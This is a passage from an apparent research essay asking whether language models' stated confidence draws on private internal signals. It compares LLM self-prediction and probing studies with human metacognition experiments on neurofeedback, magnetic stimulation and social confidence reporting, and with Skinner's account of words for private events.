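At the best layer, however, the probe beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.81. Part of this lead may be luck, because the probe's score is the best from 21 layers, while the word counts were used in only one classifier. Word counts were also much less useful for school arithmetic, where their AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, so how much a speaker can predict from public features depends heavily on the questions. These scores are also for predicting whether answers were consistent, which is different from whether they were right.

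### Can another model predict the mistakes as well?

A small encoder or a list of words is a weak outside predictor. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model predicts whether its own answers are right better than another large model does. They collected answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and labeled each answer right or wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on roughly 10,000 examples to predict these labels, both for their own answers and for each other's. They measured confidence as the probability that the predicting model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was right.

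In one version of the test, the predictor saw the question and the full response. In the other, it saw only the question and had to predict whether the named model would get it right. Each cell below gives the share of correct predictions, followed by the AUROC.

| Answers by | Predictor | Response shown | Response hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 80.7% / 0.79 | 77.6% / 0.75 |
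| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.4% / 0.88 | 78.2% / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 84.6% / 0.84 | 83.1% / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 84.4% / 0.78 | 82.8% / 0.73 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did when both models were given Llama's response. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since a model that knows the right answer can check the response against it. Neither model can make this check when the response is hidden, and the two then predicted Llama's success about equally well.

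Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right and Qwen gets 83.5%, so predicting success every time would have been right about as often as these fine-tuned models were. This makes AUROC a better guide than the percentages in the last column. With the response hidden, AUROC averaged about 0.01 higher when a model predicted its own success than when it predicted the other's. A gap this small gives little reason to think that either model had a useful private signal about its answers.

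The same pattern appeared without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models judge their own and each other's responses, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. For instance, Mistral-7B judged its own responses with an AUROC of 0.63, while Qwen3-8B judged those same responses with an AUROC of 0.84.

If self-prediction offers no advantage, a predictor might do better by learning from many models' records. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the responses of eight models, including itself, and called the result a generalized correctness model. It predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.84 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. The generalized model was trained on more examples, but seven eighths of them came from other models. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, which had contributed nothing to its training, with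 an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.85 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini alone.

To find out what information such predictors use, the researchers gave them the question alone, then the question with the chosen answer letter, and finally the full response. Adding the answer letter raised the single-record predictor's accuracy by 4 percentage points and the generalized model's by 7, presumably because they could compare the letter with what they had learned about the subject. The full response helped further because its phrasing is informative. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" conveys more than "4" alone.

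When Xiao and colleagues moved the generalized model from MMLU to trivia questions, it still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.11 instead of 0.02. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data lowered the error to 0.03. A speaker that learned to report confidence from public features might likewise become miscalibrated when the questions change.

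### Questions on which models disagree

If two models have learned the same facts, one model's estimate of whether it can answer a question correctly will also predict whether the other can. This overlap could hide any private information the second model has about its own success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this effect.

In one study, researchers gave questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recorded each model's hidden states before it answered. To predict whether a given model would answer correctly, they trained a self-probe on that model's hidden states and peer-probes on the other models' hidden states. On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage over the best peer-probes, much as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

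However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A peer-probe could therefore do well by predicting whether the peer itself would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Self-probes beat peer-probes on these questions for all three models on all three factual datasets, but had no advantage on the two mathematical datasets.

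The researchers describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This means that, averaged over layers, the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the peer-probe's AUROC and a perfect score, not that its accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. In a version of the analysis that included a larger peer, the self-probe's lead for Gemma on trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of roughly 0.50 for the peer-probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. At the most informative layer the lead was 0.081, but the self-probe still reached only about 0.56. The hidden states seem to contain some private information about these questions, though the probes could extract very little of it.

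The restriction to disagreements also makes the lead harder to interpret. If Gemma succeeds on such a question, Llama must have failed, so a peer-probe that has learned to predict Llama's success from signs that Gemma knows the answer will be wrong exactly when those signs are right. Llama's self-probe could then look better by comparison even if Llama had no private signal. Ashuach and colleagues considered whether the questions might be harder and replied that greater difficulty should have hurt both kinds of probe equally, but this doesn't address the misleading peer signal. Still, such a signal would itself be private information in the peer, so the lead is evidence that at least some of the models have private information.

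The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, and then grew. This pattern fits Ashuach and colleagues' suggestion that the advantage reflects whether the model retrieves a particular fact from memory. Two models may have learned different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any observer can see.

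Even for factual questions, much of the signal was available to anyone who could read the question. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested whether the confidence a model states in words adds anything to what an outsider can already predict, which neither of the studies above did. It used a measure that an outsider can compute from the course of a model's reasoning. On medical questions, a Gemini model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 by itself but added only 0.002 to the outsider's measure. On a harder version of MMLU, a Claude model's stated confidence added 0.112. The gain in the Claude case shows that the report contained information this outsider lacked, though a better-informed outsider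 might already have had it.

The results about correctness also may not extend to self-knowledge in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior helped others predict that behavior better than explanations by models from other families did, even when those other models were stronger. An outsider that knows more about the world has an advantage in judging whether a model's answer is right, because that depends on the world as well as the model. It may lack that advantage when predicting what the model will do.

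### Private information and internal causes

Xiao and colleagues conclude that reliable confidence estimation is a skill that models can learn from records of past performance and doesn't rely on introspection. Their results support the first claim by showing that a model can predict correctness well without being the model that answered. But if an observer predicts a speaker's mistakes as well as the speaker does, that shows only that the speaker has no useful private information, and the speaker's report may still depend on an internal state.

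In the example of famous events, a friend who knows which events are famous can perfectly predict which 30 dates the speaker knows, so the speaker's own reports can't be more accurate. Yet the speaker may give each report by trying to recall the date and noticing whether one comes to mind. Suppose the speaker then forgets the date of one famous event. A speaker who reports from recall will become less confident about that date, but one who judges by the event's fame will not. Before the lapse, both would have given the same reports, and the friend's predictions would have matched them.

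The comparison is even weaker evidence when the observer knows more than the speaker. A history teacher can mark a pupil's exam more reliably than the pupil can because the teacher knows more history, but the pupil's doubts may still have an internal source. Qwen's success with Llama's visible responses is a similar case. The test with hidden responses is fairer, but even if the two models tie, Llama's own predictions may have come from an internal signal that happened to match the public features.

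An observer may also be using the speaker's internal signal indirectly. If doubt makes a model write "I believe the answer is 4", anyone who reads the response can use that wording as evidence of the doubt. Xiao and colleagues found that phrasing helps to predict correctness, though they didn't test what caused the phrasing. Training a speaker to inform its listeners encourages it to express such doubts, so successful training could make them less private while the speaker's reports depend on them as much as before.

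An accurate confidence report may come from public features alone, so we can't infer introspection from accuracy. But we also can't infer that a model used only public features just because an observer could have produced the same report from them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, presents evidence that models compute their stated confidence from an internal assessment made after the answer. A model could do that without being more accurate than an observer who uses only public features.

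Finding private information in a model doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may never use that information when it states its confidence. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to make the predictions, and the models themselves never gave a confidence report. A probe shows that someone with access to the hidden states could extract the information. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is correlational.

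Models do seem to leave such information unused. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly over repeated attempts, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. This signal lies almost at right angles to the one for stated confidence, so the stated figure plausibly draws on something else. This isn't proof, since two signals can lie in different directions and still rise and fall together across questions. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found a similar mismatch in multi-step tasks. Probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, while its stated confidence mainly reflected whether the final output looked plausible.

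A report can also depend on an internal state and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence on a scale of labeled categories separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. It predicted the later decision better, by a median of 0.13. In two Gemma models, the hidden state immediately after the answer contained information about that decision. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. If this is correct, the reports have an internal source, and their low accuracy is not evidence against it.

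To learn whether a report uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the report changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that erases the information a probe has found and then measures the effect on the model's behavior. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that work found that how well a probe can read a property need not correspond to how much the property matters for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the method assumes researchers can remove one property without disturbing others. If erasing a signal of doubt also damages the model's representation of the question, the confidence report may change even though it never depended on that signal.

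## Is human confidence also social, and does it still draw on internal signals?

People also learn from listeners how to report their confidence. Parents ask children whether they're sure, teachers correct pupils who guess too boldly, and friends stop trusting someone who is often certain and wrong. The argument from correlation therefore applies to people too. A person could learn to sound confident about capitals and doubtful about obscure dates without noticing anything about how a particular answer came to mind. A common reply is that people learn and use confidence reports socially but still base them partly on internal signals. If so, changing those signals should change the reports, and psychologists can test this by altering brain activity.

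### Metacognition within one person and between people

Shea and colleagues give this reply a theoretical basis by distinguishing two kinds of mental process. System 1 processes are fast and automatic, and many can run at once. System 2 processes are slow, handle one thing at a time and depend on working memory, which has limited capacity. In this account, system 1 metacognition is implicit and helps to control processes within one person, while system 2 metacognition is explicit and helps people to coordinate with one another.

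Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, illustrate the difference with skilled typists, who automatically slow down slightly on the keystroke after an error. Typists can also report the error, but different factors affect the slowing and the reporting.

Shea and colleagues assign three kinds of work to system 2 metacognition:

- It puts metacognitive information into a form that a person can report, such as "I'm not sure".
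- It works out what to do about that information, such as trying harder, starting again or giving less weight to one person's opinion.
- It infers how reliable an answer is from several cues, each of which may be weak.

People need this inference only when they lack direct access to a suitable signal. With direct access, they base their confidence on the same information as the decision, or on some property of that information, such as how much more evidence they have for "Canberra" than for "Sydney". When they infer their confidence, they use information from outside the decision process. For example, people can learn that conflicting evidence slows them down, and then become less confident when they notice that they answered slowly. They can judge another person's confidence from the speed of that person's movements in the same way. Shea and colleagues expect direct access in perceptual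 decisions and inference in predictions such as how easy something will be to learn. They also expect inference to produce more errors.

Response time is a public cue, since an observer with a stopwatch can measure it too. But if competition between "Canberra" and "Sydney" caused the delay, a person who infers doubt from the delay is still relying indirectly on an internal signal, the competition between the two answers.

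Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their theory is limited. Animal studies give fairly good support to the claim that reliability signals exist without any communication. Animals are more likely to opt out of a decision when it is difficult, and in some experiments this behavior corresponded more closely to the activity of neurons in particular brain areas than to the properties of the stimulus. That suggests the animals weren't just reacting to difficulty that anyone could see. The claim that explicit metacognition evolved for communication is more speculative. If it is right, preventing people from discussing their confidence during an unfamiliar joint task should harm their performance in a way that preventing them from discussing the task itself does not.

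### Learning what a feeling of doubt means

Heyes and colleagues argue that people acquire explicit metacognition largely through cultural learning, which means learning what another person already knows. They divide what people have to learn into discrimination, interpretation and broadcasting.

Discrimination means telling metacognitive feelings apart from other feelings. Someone who is afraid of a bear shouldn't mistake the fear for uncertainty about having seen one. People do make such mistakes. In one experiment, briefly showing people a disgusted face slightly changed their confidence in an unrelated perceptual task. In another, people's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones after they took a drug that blocks noradrenaline, a chemical involved in bodily arousal. These experiments show that a confidence report can depend on an internal state unrelated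 to whether the answer is right. Other people can help a learner tell the feelings apart, as when a coach tells nervous athletes that they are "keyed up" rather than unprepared.

Interpretation means learning what a feeling indicates. People usually take a statement that is easy to process as familiar or true. But when experimenters made false statements easy to process and true statements hard to process, participants began to treat ease as a sign that a statement was false. This shows that people can learn a new meaning for ease, but they may not have relied on the feeling of ease. If the statements were made difficult by reducing the contrast between the text and its background, participants could have learned a rule about the contrast itself.

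Broadcasting means expressing confidence in a way that others understand. People have to agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", and ideally also on whether "sure" means an 85% or a 75% chance of being right. People from the same culture mostly agree on which words are stronger but not on the exact probabilities. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (2023) cites many studies in which the same word or number reflected very different degrees of uncertainty in different people.

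The best evidence for cultural learning comes from training. Heyes and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on confidence judgments in a perceptual task improved calibration in both that task and a memory task. This suggests that people learned something more general than how to respond to particular images. But someone who is overconfident on every task can improve their calibration by lowering every report, without getting better at noticing which answers are doubtful.

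Comparisons between cultures have a similar gap. They show clearly that culture influences how confident people sound, but it is less clear whether culture influences how well people detect their own mistakes. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence overall in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination). Twin studies have found a genetic contribution to people's overall level of confidence, but none had examined discrimination.

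### Why pairs share their doubts

A well-known 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues showed why listeners value confidence reports. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes how pairs of people in the experiment made individual and joint decisions in a perceptual task. Their joint decisions were more accurate because they shared their confidence and used it to judge who was right. Shea and colleagues cite an interpretation on which each person communicated a single number that summarized the strength of their internal perceptual signal relative to its noise. Someone with a strong but unreliable impression would then express less confidence than someone with an equally strong but more reliable one.

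Pairs can sometimes benefit from sharing confidence without discussion. *Does interaction matter?* (2014) compared discussion with a rule that selects the more confident person's answer. The rule was as accurate as discussion when the two people were about equally reliable, but less accurate when one was more reliable than the other. When people interacted, they took into account how credible each other's confidence was. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2021) reports that pairs can also share confidence implicitly through touch. The benefits of sharing confidence therefore don't by themselves explain why people report it explicitly.

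### Reporting the same decision to different partners

If people's confidence reports are only partly social, they should depend on both the listener and the decision itself. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to separate these influences. Its 28 subjects judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right. Some of the dots moved together while the others moved randomly, and the task was easier when a larger share moved together. Subjects learned which of four partners they had on that trial only after they chose a direction. They then reported their confidence from 1 to 6, and the computer selected the answer with the higher reported confidence as the pair's joint answer.

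The researchers simulated all four partners but told the subjects that the partners' responses came from real people. Each partner was as accurate as the subject, but the partners differed in average confidence. Subjects expected a bonus for correct joint answers, and the best strategy was to match the partner's average confidence.

To see why, suppose that two people are each sure of their answer on half of the trials, independently of each other. Each is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% of the time when unsure. If the subject reports 6 when sure and 5 when unsure, while the partner reports 2 and 1, the computer always selects the subject's answer. The pair is then right 75% of the time, no more often than the subject would be alone. If the subject also reports 2 and 1, the computer selects an answer from someone who is sure whenever at least one of them is, which happens on three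 quarters of the trials. The pair is now right

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 82.5\%$$

of the time. Here the subject matches the partner's average while still giving a higher report when sure than when unsure.

The subjects learned about the partners in a practice session and then did the task in a brain scanner, where they no longer saw the partner's response or the joint result after each trial. Their reported confidence rose with the share of dots that moved together (*t* = 6.95) and with the partner's average confidence (*t* = 4.82). The two influences did not detectably interact (*t* = −0.03), so a confident partner seems to have raised the reports by about the same amount whether the dots were easy or difficult to judge. We would expect this if subjects first formed a sense of confidence and then adjusted it for the listener.

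However, the behavior alone doesn't show that the sense of confidence came from an internal signal. Anyone watching the screen could see how clearly the dots moved together and judge how difficult a trial was. Subjects could have based their reports on this visible difficulty and adjusted them for the partner.

Bang and colleagues estimated each subject's private confidence, meaning the confidence the subject would have reported without a partner to adjust to. They fitted a statistical model to data from the practice session to predict reports from the share of dots moving together, the time the subject took to choose, and the partner. They then applied the model to the trials in the scanner with the partner's influence set to zero. Including response time made the estimate more sensitive to the particular decision, since subjects could take different amounts of time over equally difficult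 displays. But the estimate is still inferred from the display and response time, so it doesn't directly measure what the subject privately felt.

The researchers compared the estimate with activity in three areas of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The dorsal and perigenual anterior cingulate cortex are on its inner (medial) surface, and the lateral frontal pole is toward its outer side. Activity in all three rose and fell with estimated private confidence. Only the dorsal cingulate area also followed the confidence that subjects reported, several seconds later. Activity in the lateral frontal pole was higher when the partner was unusually confident or unusually doubtful, the cases that required the largest adjustments. Its activity was also more closely coupled to that of the dorsal cingulate area when a subject's report was further from their estimated private confidence.

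Bang and colleagues therefore propose that medial areas support a private sense of confidence, while the lateral frontal pole helps convert it into a report suited to the listener. They suggest that people whose reports poorly predict their accuracy might be converting their confidence into reports inconsistently, rather than lacking insight. But because brain imaging is correlational, it shows which activity accompanied the private estimate and the adjustment, not whether altering that activity would have changed either.

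### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together, so researchers studying the causes of confidence need to change one without the other. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) did this by rewarding people for producing particular patterns of brain activity. They first scanned the brains of 17 people judging the direction of moving dots and rating their confidence from 1 to 4. They then trained a computer program to distinguish high from low confidence using patterns of activity in frontal and parietal brain areas.

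Ten of these people then did two days of training to raise their confidence and two days to lower it, at least a week apart and in varying order. After each trial, a disc showed how closely their brain activity matched the target pattern, and a larger disc earned them more money. The researchers told them to make the disc as large as possible but didn't tell them it had anything to do with confidence. When asked afterward which training they had done first, five guessed right and four guessed wrong.

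Confidence moved in the intended direction in nine of ten cases of upward training and seven of ten cases of downward training. Upward training raised confidence by an estimated 0.37 points on the four-point scale when it came first. Downward training had about a third of that effect, and both kinds of training had much less effect in the second week. People's accuracy in judging the dots did not detectably change.

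The evidence is better for the upward effect than for the downward effect. People who were better at producing the high-confidence pattern showed larger increases in confidence, with a correlation of 0.70. For the low-confidence pattern, the correlation was only 0.08. The average fall in confidence reached *p* = 0.047 in a one-sided test, and only after the researchers scaled up the second-week changes to compensate for the weaker effect of training that week. The study had ten participants, so the results need confirmation in a larger group.

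Cortese and colleagues also considered whether their training had changed only how people reported their confidence. They thought this unlikely, partly because upward training raised confidence mainly for wrong answers, so confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If people had simply reported higher confidence across the board, it should have separated them as well as before. But the loss did not differ significantly between upward and downward training, and the researchers accept that the reporting process may have changed as well. They suggest testing whether people whose confidence has risen also give the dots more weight when combining them with other evidence. A positive result would show that the training changed how people use their confidence, not just how they report it.

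The program learned to recognize activity that accompanied high confidence reports, which may not be the activity that indicates whether an answer is right. The experiment gives good reason to think that reports have an internal cause people can't identify, but it doesn't establish that this cause is what usually makes the reports accurate.

In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) disturbed activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, by sending magnetic pulses through the skull (transcranial magnetic stimulation). In one experiment, 17 people judged which of two patches contained a faint striped pattern. In another, 18 people judged whether a striped pattern was horizontal or vertical. Participants used the left hand for one answer and the right hand for the other, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

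Each side of the premotor cortex is mainly involved in movements of the opposite hand. Each person received the pulse on only one side, so it hit the side for the answering hand on some trials but not others. The pulse came either a tenth of a second after the pattern appeared or immediately after the answer.

The side the pulse hit had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, calculated from the published coefficients for pulses before the answer.

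| Experiment | Pulse on the side for the answering hand | Pulse on the side for the other hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which patch? | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Horizontal or vertical? | 0.95 | 0.63 |

In both experiments, confidence was less informative when the pulse hit the side of the brain that controls the hand not used to answer. When the researchers stimulated the primary motor cortex, which controls movements more directly, in a separate group of 17 people, they found no such effect. So the result is unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing movement.

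The timing of the pulse made no clear difference to this pattern. Since a pulse after the answer can't change it, this suggests that confidence depends partly on what happens in the brain after a decision. The evidence is weaker for the later pulses alone, because only the earlier pulses clearly reduced how informative confidence was relative to performance on the task.

They could not determine how the pulse worked. It might have strengthened the evidence for one of the two answers or added noise to the confidence ratings. Noise could make the ratings less informative without revealing much about the signal that normally guides them.

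Later findings agree only in part. *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* (2019) found that people were more confident when their muscles had moved slightly before they answered, regardless of which hand moved, whereas the side mattered in the magnetic stimulation study. The 2019 paper suggests that people may have interpreted the slight movements as errors they had corrected in time. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments* (2020) found that stimulating the primary motor cortex affected people's ratings of how clearly they had seen something. Fleming and colleagues had found no effect on confidence from stimulating the same area, but awareness and confidence ratings may have different causes.

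Results for the prefrontal cortex have also varied. Cortese and colleagues mention one experiment in which magnetic stimulation made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy and another in which stimulating a different part of this region made it a better one. Still, *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023), a wider review, lists several studies of people and monkeys in which damage or temporary disruption to the region changed confidence without changing task performance.

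### Reading out the decision or evaluating it separately

These experiments raise the question of how confidence can change while the decision stays the same. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models. In all three, dots move left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = 1), and the person answers "right" if a noisy internal signal *x* is above zero and "left" otherwise.

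In the first-order model, confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the decision. If both directions are equally likely and the noise has variance σ², the probability that the dots are moving right is

$$P(d=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x/\sigma^2}}.$$

If σ is 1 and *x* is 0.5, the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. A stronger signal gives higher confidence. But confidence can't fall below 50%, because the person would have given the other answer if the signal had favored it. So the model can't explain how people immediately recognize some of their own mistakes.

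The postdecisional model solves this problem by letting more evidence arrive after the decision. Suppose the signal is 0.5 at first, so the person answers "right", but a new signal of −1.5 then arrives with the same amount of noise. The total is now −1, and the formula gives a 12% chance that the answer was correct, so the person has good reason to think it was wrong.

In the second-order model, the decision depends on one signal and confidence on another. The two signals may overlap, but they have at least partly different noise. The person uses the confidence signal *x*<sub>conf</sub> together with the action *a*, which is the answer already given, to work out which direction is more likely:

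$$P(d \mid x_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto P(x_{\text{conf}} \mid d)\, P(a \mid x_{\text{conf}}, d).$$

Suppose the two signals have independent noise and σ is 1 for both. The decision signal then gives the correct answer 84% of the time. If the person answers "right" and the confidence signal is neutral, confidence is 84%, because the answer is evidence about the direction. If the confidence signal is −1, which favors "left", confidence falls to 42%. The person suspects a mistake but still gives some weight to having chosen "right".

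Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same calculation someone would use to judge another person's answer. An observer who has also seen the dots can combine their own impression with what they know of the other person's usual reliability. In their model, self-evaluation is an inference about one's own decision system rather than a direct observation of it. But the inference still depends on an internal signal, to a degree that can vary. In the example, changing that signal from 0 to −1 halves the person's confidence. If the confidence signal carried no information, the person would report 84% every time, like the earlier speaker who attached the same "80%" to every answer about capitals.

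Mistaken beliefs can also distort the inference. For instance, people who overestimate the reliability of their decision signal will give too much weight to the fact that they chose an answer. Feedback from others could presumably correct this belief, which is one way social learning might improve confidence without changing the internal signal.

The second-order model predicts that people's confidence will track their accuracy better when they rate it after answering than before, because their answer gives them more information. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an anagram experiment that another team published while they were revising their paper. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding better separated their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it before. However, the participants who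 decided first may also have had more time to think about the word, so the postdecisional model could also explain the result.

The effect of stimulating the premotor cortex fits the idea that people use information about their own actions. The scans by Cortese and colleagues also count against the idea that confidence is a simple readout of the motion signal. The strength of that signal in people's brain activity predicted whether they judged the direction correctly, but did not reliably predict their confidence. This evidence is limited because brain scanners measure such signals only roughly. In two visual areas, the signal did predict confidence slightly better than chance before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

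The same part of the brain can make a decision and separately evaluate it. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review research on confidence and error detection in *Metacognition in human decision-making* and conclude that both rely on further processing after a decision, in the same systems that made it. Fleming and Daw's model allows for this, because the same brain activity at a later time can serve as the confidence signal. This flexibility also makes the model harder to refute, since it includes the first-order and postdecisional models as special cases, and Fleming and Daw don't claim that all confidence reports require anything more complicated.

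### Confidence from cues

Psychologists who study memory have long doubted that people have direct access to how much they know. In research by Asher Koriat that Fleming discusses, people who were trying to recall something difficult were more confident that they would recognize the right answer when more related information came to mind. According to Fleming, such findings led to the broader view that people infer their confidence from cues, some helpful and some not. Other cues include how easily an answer comes to mind and how long it takes.

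A misleading cue can make confidence rise while accuracy falls. In an experiment that Heyes and colleagues describe, people tried to recognize faces they had seen earlier. When the test photographs were brighter, people were less accurate but more confident, presumably because the brighter faces were easier to process. Anyone can see how bright a photograph is, so an observer who knew about this tendency could have predicted the rise in confidence without knowing what a particular person remembered.

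Another of Koriat's theories, the self-consistency model, makes confidence partly a judgment about other people. According to Shea and colleagues, it assumes that people implicitly know how others would answer and become more confident when they expect agreement. Confidence would then be a good guide when most people are right but a poor one when most are wrong. If most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, expecting agreement would make them more confident in that wrong answer. Koriat also found that pairs of people continue to rely on confidence when it is misleading, so two people can do worse together than one would alone.

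This research is strong evidence that confidence is not always a direct and accurate readout of knowledge, but it doesn't show that confidence has no internal source. How much information comes to mind is a fact about the person that an observer may be unable to see. If more came to mind on another occasion, the person would be more confident about the same question. The brightness of a photograph, by contrast, is a misleading cue that anyone can see. Confidence based on either is called "cue-based", so whether a report is grounded depends on what the cue is and whether it indicates what the person knows.

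Nisbett and Wilson raised a more general doubt in their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

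Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's accounts of what had influenced them with the guesses of observers who knew only the situation. The observers guessed about as well as the people themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior using shared beliefs about causes, even when they think they are looking inward. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, likewise argues that people have very limited access to the processes behind their own behavior. But he adds that discussing perceptual experiences with others can help people detect faint signals more accurately, even if nobody tells them who was right.

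The comparison with observers has the same limitation as the test Xiao and colleagues applied to language models, because equally good answers can have different causes. The shoppers provide stronger evidence, because they denied that position mattered when the experimenters knew from the overall pattern of choices that it did.

However, the shoppers were explaining what had caused a choice, and a confidence report doesn't have to explain anything. Someone can correctly report being unsure whether Canberra is Australia's capital while being wrong about why they're unsure. Similarly, the confidence of people in the neurofeedback experiment changed with the training, but they didn't know what the training was for. Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore give us good reason to distrust people's explanations of their confidence, but much less reason to think that the confidence has no internal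 cause.

### How far is "partly grounded" justified?

There is strong evidence that confidence is partly social. Subjects changed their reports to suit a partner whose identity they learned only after making the decision, so the partner can't have influenced the decision. To show that confidence also draws on internal signals, a study must show that an internal state causes the report and that this state carries information about whether the answer is right. Cortese and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that an internal state causes the report, but they selected the brain activity for its relation to confidence, not accuracy. The magnetic stimulation study comes closer to meeting both requirements, since the pulse made confidence less informative while accuracy stayed the same, but added noise could have the same effect.

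Human confidence reports therefore probably depend partly on internal signals in simple perceptual tasks. None of these experiments shows how large that part is, and it probably varies. Someone judging faint stripes may get a useful signal from the decision itself, while someone predicting how well they will remember a list of words may have to rely on ease, familiarity and general beliefs about memory. The evidence is less direct for factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, because the neurofeedback and premotor experiments both used visual judgments.

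A stronger test would combine the methods of Bang and Cortese. Researchers could alter the brain activity associated with doubt and then ask people to report their confidence to several different partners. If people adjust an internal sense of confidence for each listener, altering that activity should shift their reports to every partner while the differences between partners remain. It should also affect decisions that people make without reporting anything, such as whether to look at the dots again. Even a clear result would apply only to people and would leave open whether language models that learn from listeners have a comparable signal.

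## Does learning a report from other people stop it from being introspective?

People seem to learn from others how to report their confidence, and still base those reports partly on internal signals. This is puzzling because the people who teach a child to say "I'm not sure" can't observe the child's doubt. They can only hear the answer, check whether it's right and watch the child's face. Psychologists and philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed, usually using pain or thought as the example.

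### Teaching words for private events

The behaviorist B. F. Skinner (1945) argued in *The operational analysis of psychological terms* that people can learn from others how to respond to private stimuli, which only the person concerned can detect. He asked how others could teach a child the word "toothache" when they have no contact with the tooth. His answer relied on reinforcement, in which others reward the child with approval or help for using a word when it fits the occasion.

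Parents who see a child take a hard knock can approve when the child says "That hurts". Skinner noted that this works only to the extent that knocks and pain usually occur together. He thought people more commonly go by the child's other reactions to the pain, such as groaning or holding a hand to the jaw, and they sometimes guess wrong. Words for public behavior can also carry over to private behavior. A child who can describe talking aloud may come to describe talking silently because, Skinner explained, silent talk may produce similar but weaker stimuli. Finally, a word for something public may transfer to a private stimulus that partly resembles it.

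A learner can respond to something different from what the teacher responds to. Skinner gave the example of a blind man learning the names of objects. He identifies them by touch, while his teacher approves or corrects his answers by sight. Skinner (1957), in *Verbal Behavior*, made a similar point about the sentence "I am opening the window". People learn to say it from others who watch them open the window, but they can say it blindfolded, going by the feel of their own movements.

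When developers train a model to report its confidence, they check its answers against an answer key, where the teacher checked by looking. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, but the model could earn it by relying on its own doubt if doubt and error coincide often enough. The earlier speaker knew 60 capitals at once and wavered over 40, getting half of those right. If a teacher approves of "I'm not sure" only when the answer is wrong, the speaker would get approval for saying it on 20 of the 40 wavering answers and on none of the other 60. That difference could teach the speaker to say "I'm not sure" when wavering, even though the teacher never detects the wavering.

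But this method doesn't ensure that private stimuli come to control the child's words. A child might keep saying "That hurts" at the sight of blood, and parents who also go by the blood would keep approving. In 1957, Skinner wrote that he had found no process that would narrow the control to private stimuli alone. He had earlier suggested that such indirect teaching explains why people never developed a stable, uniform vocabulary for private events.

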